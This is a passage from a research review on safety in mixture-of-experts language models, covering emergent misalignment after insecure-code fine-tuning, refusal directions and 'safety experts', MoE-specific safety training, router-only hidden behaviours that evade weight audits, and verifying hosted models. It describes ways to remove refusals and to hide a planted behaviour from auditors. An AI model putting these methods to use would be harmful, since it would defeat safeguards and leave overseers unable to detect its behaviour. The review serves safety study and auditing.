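Subtracting the copying result from the mathematics result isolates the effect of training on mathematical reasoning. By this measure, the MoE model did better in every pair, including Mixtral and Mistral 7B, where the effects were 3.3 and 4.1 points. The advantage was only about one point, or three requests out of 300, in three of the four pairs. It was clear only in the Qwen pair, where the effect was 3.6 points for the MoE model and 10.9 for the dense one.

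The researchers also rewrote the training solutions so that the reasoning took shortcuts but still reached the right answer. Harmful replies then rose by an average of 12.85 points in the dense models and 16.77 in the MoE models. This time the MoE models had the larger increase, probably because of Mixtral again. The researchers also tested careless reasoning in the prompt instead of the training data. Mixtral did worse than Mistral 7B with all three kinds of careless reasoning, but in the other pairs the MoE model did better in all nine comparisons.

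One proposed explanation for the MoE models' resistance is that they use different neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward networks) for reasoning and safety. Supporters cite a finding that 83% of the layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B have no neurons that matter for both. But the researchers mainly measured this overlap in the four dense models and left a comparison with MoE models to future work.

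The 83% figure also means little without a baseline, because an MoE layer has many more neurons, so two small sets of them are less likely to overlap by chance. Suppose a dense layer has 10,000 neurons and an MoE layer has 100,000, and an analysis marks 100 neurons in each layer as important for reasoning and 100 as important for safety. If it marked them at random, the two sets would have no neurons in common in about 37% of the dense layers and 90% of the MoE layers.

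### Emergent misalignment in small MoE models

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have given more attention to the idea that sparsity protects a model. In the original 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for. A copy trained on secure code gave none. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

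*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The researchers fine-tuned the models on insecure code and unsafe medical advice and found less emergent misalignment in the sparser ones. They suggest that developers could use sparsity to contain the effect.

Three models are too few to establish this. Even if sparsity had no influence, three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six. The models also come from three developers with different approaches to safety training, and the least sparse, Mixtral, is again the oldest.

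Qwen3-30B-A3B's misalignment rate reportedly stayed below 1% even when training changed all the weights, but this result has another likely explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which the dense Qwen3-32B also showed no emergent misalignment from insecure code. The two models belong to the same family and have similar total sizes, so something they share, such as their training, may protect them.

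Early in 2026, two hackathon participants tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, another MoE model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active. They trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once by updating every weight, and repeated both runs with secure code. They then collected 1,200 answers from each of 35 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and during training. No checkpoint gave more than seven misaligned answers (0.6%).

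The only sign of an effect was weak. When training on insecure code updated every weight, nine of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints, compared with none from the original model or the copies trained on secure code.

The contrast with GPT-4o's 20% doesn't show that routing protected Nemotron. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's architecture, so it may be an MoE model too. The hackathon team also had no dense version of Nemotron to test. Nemotron is unusual in that many of its layers replace attention with Mamba, a component that carries forward a compressed summary of earlier text. The team ran each kind of training only once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. A language model judged the answers from nine checkpoints, but the team checked the other 26 with keyword searches and by hand, which might miss less obvious misalignment.

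Standard questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, about as rarely as Nemotron. When the system prompt mentioned coding, the rate was 25.0%. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model. Nemotron may not behave this way, because its training data contained no harmless conversations, but this would be easy to check with coding prompts.

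### Large differences among dense models

Dense models behave differently from one another, so even a well-run test of one MoE model is weak evidence about the effect of the architecture. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) trained four dense models and one MoE model, gpt-oss-20b, on the same code and asked them the eight standard questions. None gave misaligned answers before this training.

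| Model | Misaligned answers after secure code | After insecure code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (dense) | 56 | 97 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 9B (dense) | 16 | 63 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B (dense) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 11 | 35 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b (MoE) | 11 | 81 | 70 |

After training on insecure code, the dense models each gave between 6 and 97 misaligned answers. Comparing gpt-oss-20b only with Gemma 2 27B would suggest that MoE models are far more vulnerable, while comparing it only with Gemma 2 2B would suggest that they are slightly safer. After subtracting the effect of secure code, gpt-oss-20b had the largest increase in misaligned answers of the five models.

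Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by superposition. If training strengthens the direction d_code, which represents insecure code, it also changes every other feature j by roughly

Δf_j ≈ α · (d_j · d_code)

where α is the strength of the training and d_j is the direction of feature j. Training on insecure code would therefore strengthen a feature for toxic language if the two directions are similar.

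The similarity was 0.17 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 in the dense models. It should have been lower than in the dense models if MoE models separated their features more cleanly, as Chaudhari and colleagues' toy networks did. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the researchers found the features with sparse autoencoders, which differ between models. Still, there is no sign in these results that routing kept the features apart. The similarity also doesn't predict behaviour well across families, since Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models.

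### Emergent misalignment in large MoE models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest comparison so far, with 12 open models from 4 to 671 billion weights. They used LoRA to train each on 5,400 examples of insecure or secure code, and repeated nearly every comparison with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 sentences, three times each. For example, when given the start of a sentence about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship if it had been trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun if it had been trained on insecure code.

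Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the alignment of the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code.

| Model | Architecture | Total weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | MoE | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
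| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dense | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Dense | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B Base | MoE | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | MoE | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dense | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 8 | 0.07 | – |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | Dense | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

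*Points of alignment lost. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference; a negative number means the model trained on insecure code scored better.*

Only two models, the MoE models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect, even though it uses only 5.5% of its weights for each token, a smaller share than Qwen3-30B-A3B. High sparsity is therefore not enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

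Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in two large MoE models using the original eight questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 82.1 out of 100 for alignment after fine-tuning on secure code and 61.0 after insecure code, a gap of 21 points. The sparser Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 83.5 and 53.5, a gap of 30 points, and GPT-4o scored 95.7 and 67.7, a gap of 28. The Qwen models therefore show no clear advantage from sparsity.

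Schreiber and Goldstein's result for gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence against the large increase that Minegishi and colleagues found, because the measurement was very imprecise. The reported p-values, 0.15 and 0.65, imply a standard error of about one point for each seed, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen3-235B would not have been statistically significant. On a separate test, the model also became significantly less truthful with one of the two seeds. For gpt-oss-120b, the standard error was only about 0.3 points, so the lack of an effect is much better evidence of resistance.

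### Size or architecture

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Larger models lost more alignment across their 12 models and GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.67, though GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. They think this explains why earlier researchers, who tested smaller models, found MoE models less vulnerable.

However, their data can't separate size from architecture, because every open model above 70 billion weights in the study is an MoE model. The study therefore can't show how a dense model with 400 billion weights would behave. They also acknowledge that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for the correlation. Minegishi and colleagues found the opposite trend in the dense Gemma 2 family, where the 27B model was far more resistant than the smaller versions. gpt-oss-120b also stayed aligned despite having more weights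 than either 70-billion-weight Llama model, perhaps because of its safety training.

If model size affects how much alignment is lost, total parameters seem to predict the loss better than active parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about half as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 70B, but on average it lost more than twice as much alignment. A developer who treats DeepSeek-V3.1 as comparable to a dense model with 37 billion parameters would probably underestimate the risk.

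The training data can matter more than either property. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned, and larger models again lost more alignment. Some of this misalignment is a direct result of the training, because the test sentences also deal with harm and human safety. Still, a model's resistance to insecure code is a poor reason to expect it to resist other harmful data.

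In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train an MoE model and two dense models from scratch on the same text, with one dense model matching the MoE model's active parameter count and the other its total. They would give all three the same safety training, then fine-tune them until they had learned the harmful task equally well. Mankash and colleagues trained comparable dense and MoE models for their interpretability work, so the initial training is feasible at a small scale. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence does not support a general claim that sparsity either protects models or makes them more vulnerable.

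### Stopping before misalignment appears

Stopping training early seems to work as a precaution for both architectures. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints saved during training and found that models often learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task with one seed and all of it with the other. The equivalent figures were 97% and 75% for Qwen3-235B, and 87% for the dense Llama 3.1 70B with the one seed that produced misalignment.

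A checkpoint passed this test if its difference from the secure-code version was not statistically significant, so it may still have been slightly misaligned. The protection also failed against adversarial prompts in one of the two large MoE models. Under these prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint did about as well as the version trained on secure code. In the medical-advice experiments, stopping early never prevented misalignment without giving up more than 10% of task performance.

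Other defences may transfer less well. *SafeMoE* reports that defences designed for dense models work less well on MoE models because they don't prevent fine-tuning from changing which experts process harmful requests.

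## Where refusal sits in mixture-of-experts models and whether interpretability tools work there

Comparisons of behaviour haven't settled whether routing makes a model safer, partly because dense models differ so much from one another. Looking inside an MoE model can show more directly which parts produce its refusals. Such work usually starts from a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in the activations mediated refusal in each of thirteen dense chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Suppressing that direction made the model answer most of the harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

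Those activations form the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to as a token passes through the network. In an MoE model, both attention and the chosen experts add to this vector, so a refusal direction measured there doesn't show where the signal came from. If it came mostly from a few experts, developers could concentrate on protecting and monitoring those. If it came mostly from attention, routing would matter less for safety.

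### A refusal direction in three MoE models

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) repeated the dense experiment on gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, a small open model that uses eight of 64 experts per layer. Each model received 100 harmful requests with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse, and with longer safety guidelines. GPT-4o judged whether each reply complied, and human raters agreed with it about 85% of the time.

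Intervening on the refusal direction of a whole layer raised compliance to between 66% and 94% in all nine combinations of model and prompt, so the finding from dense models also holds for these models. Marbut and colleagues then used directions computed only from the experts' output. At the layer where the first intervention had worked best, using a single expert recovered an average of 54% of that intervention's effect, and using all the active experts recovered 61%. Both figures rose to 78% when the researchers could choose any layer.

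| Model | Complies with no intervention | Complies, whole layer | One expert, same layer | Active experts, same layer | One expert, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 81% | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 82% | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| OLMoE | 50% | 92% | 97% | 78% | 89% |

*Averages over the three system prompts. The last three columns give compliance as a share of the whole-layer result.*

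The average of 54% describes none of the three models well. It also includes requests the models would have answered anyway, so an intervention that did nothing would score 27%. Counting only the compliance each intervention added, one expert at the fixed layer recovered about 93% of the effect in OLMoE, 45% in gpt-oss-20b and none in Mixtral. The OLMoE result is the weakest evidence of the three, because that model refused only about half of the requests without intervention.

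A low score doesn't always mean that refusal survived. When the intervention used a single expert at the fixed layer, gpt-oss-20b refused only 3% of requests but complied with just 38%. The other 59% of replies were incoherent or off-topic. The expert may have carried much of the refusal signal along with other things the model needed, or the intervention may have damaged the model.

System prompts made the experts less important. The two fixed-layer interventions recovered an average of 76% of the effect without a system prompt and 49% with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal learned in training, while attention carries the instruction to refuse from the system prompt. This is plausible because only attention moves information between tokens, but they didn't test attention separately. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen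 (2026) found that refusal in a quantized MoE model with 320 billion weights also depends jointly on several kinds of component.

### Why routing is a poor guide to refusal

Researchers often look for "safety experts" by counting how often the router selects each expert on harmful and harmless prompts. Marbut and colleagues did this with 200 prompts of each kind. In gpt-oss-20b, the router selected most experts about equally often on both kinds, but it ranked a few first much more often on one kind than the other.

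Those counts were a poor guide to which experts affected refusal. The correlation between an expert's routing preference and a measure of its effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations. In gpt-oss-20b, directions from experts with a strong routing preference produced average compliance of 19% to 32%, compared with 10% to 13% for directions from randomly chosen other experts. Directions from strong-preference experts had no significant advantage in Mixtral or OLMoE, and in Mixtral those from random experts produced more compliance under both safety prompts.

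Counting only the top-ranked expert for each token also exaggerates how specialised the experts are. gpt-oss-20b uses four experts for each token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the preferences were spread over many more experts.

The mismatch is easier to understand from the formula for an MoE layer. If r is the refusal direction, expert i adds g_i(x) · (r · E_i(x)) to it, where g_i(x) is the expert's mixing weight and is zero when the router doesn't choose it. The expert's share of the refusal signal is therefore

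share_i = mean over harmful prompts of g_i(x) · (r · E_i(x)) − the same mean over harmless prompts

Routing counts measure only how often g_i(x) is above zero. Suppose the mixing weight is 1 whenever the router chooses an expert. Expert A handles 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones but always adds just 0.1 along r, so its share is 0.08. Expert B handles half of each and adds 2 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, so its share is 1. Comparing routing counts would identify A and miss B, although B contributes more than twelve times as much.

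*Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different setting. Giving the same model extra context can change which experts it uses, but this change had only a limited effect later in the network. The paper recommends using routing to find where the computation differs and intervening on behaviour to establish whether the difference matters.

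### Are safety functions concentrated in a few experts?

Several other studies attribute safety in MoE models to a few experts. In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that a model uses heavily on plain harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions. They disabled these experts and measured how often the model refused plain harmful requests.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal before | Refusal after |
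|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Disabling twelve experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.2% of the total, lowered its refusal rate by 22 points, which is a large drop for such a small intervention. But the refusal rate was still more than three-quarters of what it had been, so most of the model's refusals didn't depend on those experts. The main results also lack a comparison with randomly disabled experts, which would show how much of the drop comes from general damage. And because the counts include the reply's tokens, some of the selected experts may specialise in generating the text of refusals rather than in determining whether the model refuses.

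*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared disabling the five or ten experts most active on safety prompts with disabling random experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In most settings, disabling the most active experts lowered safety more. The random comparison makes this better evidence that some experts matter more than others. On a set of difficult jailbreaks, however, disabling random experts also substantially harmed the Qwen model.

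*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety-critical experts" for nearly the opposite group. Its method, RASA, selects experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request stated plainly, so these experts may be producing the harmful answers. RASA should therefore usually leave out the experts that Lai and colleagues would select.

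RASA also selected more than a few experts in OLMoE. It chose 128 of the model's 1,024 experts for each batch of training data, and between 234 and 265 in total. All of them were in the first six of the model's 16 layers, which have 384 experts, so RASA selected more than 60% of the experts in those layers. Liang and colleagues attribute this concentration in early layers to routing, which varies most from batch to batch there. The average difference between successful jailbreaks and refusals was about the same size in every layer.

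Liang and colleagues tested their selection by restoring the selected experts' original weights in the repaired OLMoE. The share of harmless replies to jailbreaks fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%, but RASA trains only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no changes to undo. The test therefore shows which experts hold the safety behaviour added by training, but gives little evidence about where the original refusals came from. A separate method that traces the model's outputs back to experts did pick many of the same ones, with an overlap of 0.58 to 0.66 (where 1 is identical), against 0.07 by chance.

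These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than their summaries suggest. Lai et al. and Sun et al. measure how much refusal a model loses without certain experts. Liang et al. look for the experts a developer should repair. Marbut et al. measure how much of the refusal signal passes through experts at all. An expert can matter in one of these ways and not in another. Together, the results suggest that some experts contribute far more to refusal than their number would predict, but that refusal also depends on many other experts and on parts of the network outside the experts, so protecting a short list of experts may not protect the model.

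### Safety training designed for MoE models

Even so, routing gives developers new ways to train for safety. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 each change a different part of the model.

| Method | What it does | Test | Unsafe replies without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMoE | Holds routing steady during fine-tuning | OLMoE, after fine-tuning on partly harmful data | 62% | 5% |
| RASA | Repairs selected experts, then the router | Qwen3-30B-A3B, three kinds of jailbreak | 91–96% | 0% |
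| MESA | Spreads safety over more experts | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 57% | 9% |
| SEAL | Trains only the shared experts | DeepSeek-MoE 16B, plain harmful requests | 61% | 9% |

*The tests differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other.*

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning changes which experts process harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. The paper measures this drift as the KL divergence between the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Its defense, SafeMoE, is for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. During fine-tuning, SafeMoE periodically adds a training step that reduces the drift on 100 harmful requests. This increases training time by about 2%.

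SafeMoE worked on all eight models tested. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe replies to 84% of test requests, and SafeMoE reduced this to 7%. For Llama 4 Scout, the rate fell from 79% to 3%. Adding safe examples to the training data was less reliable, though it cut the rate for Qwen1.5-MoE from 49% to 11%.

These results don't prove that changes in routing cause the loss of refusals. Drift and unsafe replies rose together during training, but both would tend to rise with continued fine-tuning on such data. The penalty also limits how much earlier layers can change their representation of harmful requests, because the router computes its scores from the activations and the penalty keeps those scores the same on such requests. A similar penalty on the activations might work just as well, and might work on dense models too.

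Holding routing steady can only preserve the refusals a model already has. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against jailbreaks, it raised the share of harmless replies by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Their own method addresses a problem in ordinary safety training, which can lower the training loss by sending harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The experts that would have complied then remain unchanged, and a new jailbreak may reach them.

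One test of whether safety gains depend on routing made safety-trained copies of OLMoE use the original model's routing while processing each jailbreak. The share of harmless replies fell from 99–100% to 54–61% after ordinary training of all the weights, but only to 94–96% after RASA. The test is easier for RASA because it changes the original routing much less, training the router to treat jailbreaks like the plain versions of the same requests. Still, the large drop after ordinary training shows that much of the apparent improvement depended on routing.

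After training on all three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies at least 98% of the time. Training on one kind protected much less against the others. In the most extreme case, a Qwen copy trained only on persuasion-based jailbreaks gave harmless replies to 0% and 6% of the other two kinds, so the repaired experts were not a general safety mechanism. The Qwen model trained on all three also refused 24% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 5%. About half of the attacks that adapted over several turns still succeeded, even with a version of RASA designed for conversations.

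MESA takes the view that safety is too concentrated and should be spread out. It ranks experts by how often the model uses them, from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least used, and gives an expert at rank f a training cost of

C(f) = 1 / ( (f + a) · (100 − f)² )

where a is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for the Qwen model. With a = 20, the cheapest expert is at rank 20. The busiest experts cost somewhat more because many already handle safety well, and the least used cost most because changing them damages other abilities. MESA then trains the chosen experts, along with the router, which learns to use them on harmful requests and to keep its original choices on ordinary ones.

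In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA raised the share of safe replies on WildJailbreak from 43.4% to 90.9%, and the score on school mathematics problems rose from 56.0% to 66.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7% safe replies but reduced the mathematics score to 16.2%. MESA's advantage was smaller in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a standard reinforcement learning method achieved 94.4% safe replies against MESA's 97.7% and kept the mathematics score just as high. Spreading safety more widely made both models more robust to disabled experts in most cases. An attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routing failed completely against both MESA and ordinary fine-tuning, so spreading safety wasn't necessary to resist it.

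*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains only the shared experts that some MoE models have, using pairs of safe and unsafe replies. It adds weights equal to at most 0.25% of the model. In four models, shared experts had only 63% to 89% of the density of neurons responding to harmful requests found in routed experts, but they have the advantage that routing can't bypass them.

| Model | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, SEAL | After malicious fine-tuning, original | After malicious fine-tuning, SEAL |
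|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 66.4% | 57.5% | 86.9% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 70.1% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 53.6% | 33.8% | 77.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.9% | 24.0% | 53.2% | 47.1% |

*Share of harmful requests that the model answered.*

SEAL works much better on plain harmful requests than on these harder tests. However, it takes little compute, lowers average ability by less than one point, and can be combined with methods that protect the router. It can't be used on models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Attention also processes every token, so applying the same training there would show whether shared experts are special or just one of several places that routing can't bypass.

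### Are neurons in experts easier to understand?

If MoE models separate concepts more cleanly, as the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues did, they should be easier to inspect. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested for this in 12 language models, using 58 concepts that included parts of speech and features of computer code and LaTeX. For each concept, they trained probes that could read only k neurons of an expert or a dense feed-forward network. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron can detect the concept well.

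The MoE models scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE, which uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Among the MoE models, sparser ones scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts for each token, beat Mixtral, which uses 25%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards a single meaning.

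However, the comparison favours MoE models because the researchers took the best result for each concept from any layer and, in MoE models, from any expert. That gives Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144 chances to find a good detector, while a dense model has only one per layer. Larger networks contain more neurons, but taking the best of thousands of results also raises the score by chance.

The other advantage comes from the data. Herbst and colleagues used 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them examples of the concept, but tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that leaves an average of about 310 tokens per expert, a quarter of them for testing. A high score is also easier to get if an expert receives mostly examples of the concept. A probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 when half the tokens are examples and 0.95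 when 90% are. Sparser models have more experts to choose from and fewer tokens for each, so both problems could produce some of the reported trend even if the neurons were no cleaner.

Two later studies also suggest that neurons in dense models may be easier to interpret than previously thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this is true of language models generally, MoE models have less room to improve on the interpretability of dense ones.

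Both findings are compatible with the results of Herbst and colleagues. A dense network might have ten neurons that each respond to one programming language. Each neuron would have a clear meaning, but none would detect code in general, so a probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) would do badly. The probes measure whether one neuron can detect a concept, not whether each neuron responds to only one concept. Experts may well have better single-neuron detectors for some concepts, but this doesn't show that dense neurons lack clear meanings.

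The advantage may also disappear outside the experts. Mankash and colleagues examined the coordinates of each layer's output and found them harder to interpret in the MoE model than in the dense model. None of the 58 concepts concerned refusal or deception, so a safety team can't assume that an MoE model has a neuron for either.

### Tracing features back to experts

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to study experts without choosing the concepts in advance. In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained them on the combined expert output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. The sum over experts makes it possible to divide each active feature's value exactly among the experts that produced it:

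f = Σ_i g_i(x) · (w · E_i(x)) + b

Here w is the vector the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and b is a constant. If a feature has a value of 5, for example, one expert might contribute 3, another 1.5 and the constant 0.5.

A few experts produced most of each feature. In layer 30, the expert with the largest mixing weight had 23% of the total weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the experts' positive contributions. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20% on average over their data. By that measure, 57% to 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

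The experts also specialised in recognisable subjects, which were narrower than code, mathematics and prose. GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 features from each expert in layer 30 and judged which fitted a theme. In one expert, 86.7% of the features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of a sample from the other experts. The equivalent figures were 78.6% and 3.5% for an expert specialising in web pages, and 78.1% and 2.0% for one specialising in geometry. Of the 128 experts, 28 dealt mainly with computing, 20 with mathematics and reasoning, and 21 with the form of text, such as punctuation.

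These results show that sparse autoencoders can produce meaningful features in an MoE model. The study has no dense comparison, so it doesn't show that they work better there than in a dense model. The results don't locate refusal either. Zhuo and colleagues named each expert after its most common themes, and an expert in layer 30 typically dominates more than 7,000 features, so a few dozen about refusal would hardly affect its name. The autoencoder also covers only what the experts add. Marbut and colleagues' results suggest that a good part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts, especially when the system prompt includes an instruction to refuse.

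The residual stream is usually a better place for a safety monitor to read from than an individual expert. Lai and colleagues found that probes on the outputs of certain experts detected harmful requests better than probes on randomly chosen nearby experts, but an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes only one token in 16, so a probe on it would miss most of a conversation. A probe on the residual stream covers every token and combines the signals from attention and all the active experts. Marbut and colleagues found refusal directions in all three of their models, which suggests that such tools can transfer, though developers still have to find the directions separately for each model.

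### Behaviour hidden in the router

An auditor who examined every expert but not the routers could miss a change in the model. In a 2026 experiment on OLMoE, changes to the routers alone gave the model a hidden behaviour. OLMoE's routers have about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the model. They determine which experts act on each token and how much each expert contributes, so the same experts can produce different behaviour in different combinations.

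An audit that compares only the experts' weights before and after such a change would find no difference. Descriptions of what each expert does could also remain accurate, because the experts still do the same things when the router selects them. Liang and colleagues' experiment with restored routing also suggests that examining only the experts can miss changes in safety, since much of the safety that ordinary training added to OLMoE disappeared when the model had to use its old routes.

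Auditors should therefore compare the router's weights with those of a trusted copy and record which experts the model uses on a fixed set of prompts. These checks won't be enough to identify a hidden behaviour, because harmless fine-tuning also changes routing, as Kim and colleagues found, and a rare trigger might not appear among the prompts. If routing has changed, auditors can run the new model with the trusted copy's routes and see whether its answers change. Zhuo and colleagues' formula could then help explain the difference by showing whether a feature became stronger because an expert's output changed or because the router gave that expert more weight.

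## Whether the version tested is the version people use

People who use a model through a hosted service, and most researchers who test it there, see only its replies, so they cannot compare its weights with a trusted copy. The host may have rounded the weights further, sent some requests to a cheaper model or misconfigured the software. A published safety result may then describe a different system from the one people use.

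### Testing a host by its replies

Several companies often host the same open model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether a host's version behaves like the weights the developer published. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the host and to a reference copy, and collects several replies from each. The auditor then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model.

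Two replies count as similar if they have the same token at many of the same positions. Let A be the average number of matching positions over pairs of replies to the same prompt. The test calculates

distance = A(reference, reference) + A(host, host) − 2 · A(reference, host)

Suppose two replies from the reference copy match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the host also match at 12, and a reply from the reference copy matches one from the host at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two copies are identical, the distance is zero on average. The auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets of replies drawn from the reference copy to find out how large a distance chance can produce.

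Using 25 prompts and an average of ten short replies to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between model families, but it detected some swaps between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one host's service for one model, covering nine hosts and four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail by chance, so most of the differences must be real. Some endpoints differed from the reference more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result is more than two years old, though, and all four models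 were dense.

### Why audits rarely find the cause

Quantization, a watermark, fine-tuning or a mistake in the sampling settings can all produce a large distance, and the distance alone doesn't show which one did. The same ambiguity arises in *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what a host runs. Outputs from different hosts of Llama 3.1 8B could differ because of heavy quantization or because of harmless differences in tokenization and chat formatting.

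Whether quantization is detected also depends on the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to the replies that Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier separated 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit copy almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 and 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. For the 8-billion-weight version, it scored 0.53 and 0.45, about the same as guessing. Gao and colleagues' own test can detect quantization in small models, so a model may still be quantized when a weaker test finds no difference.

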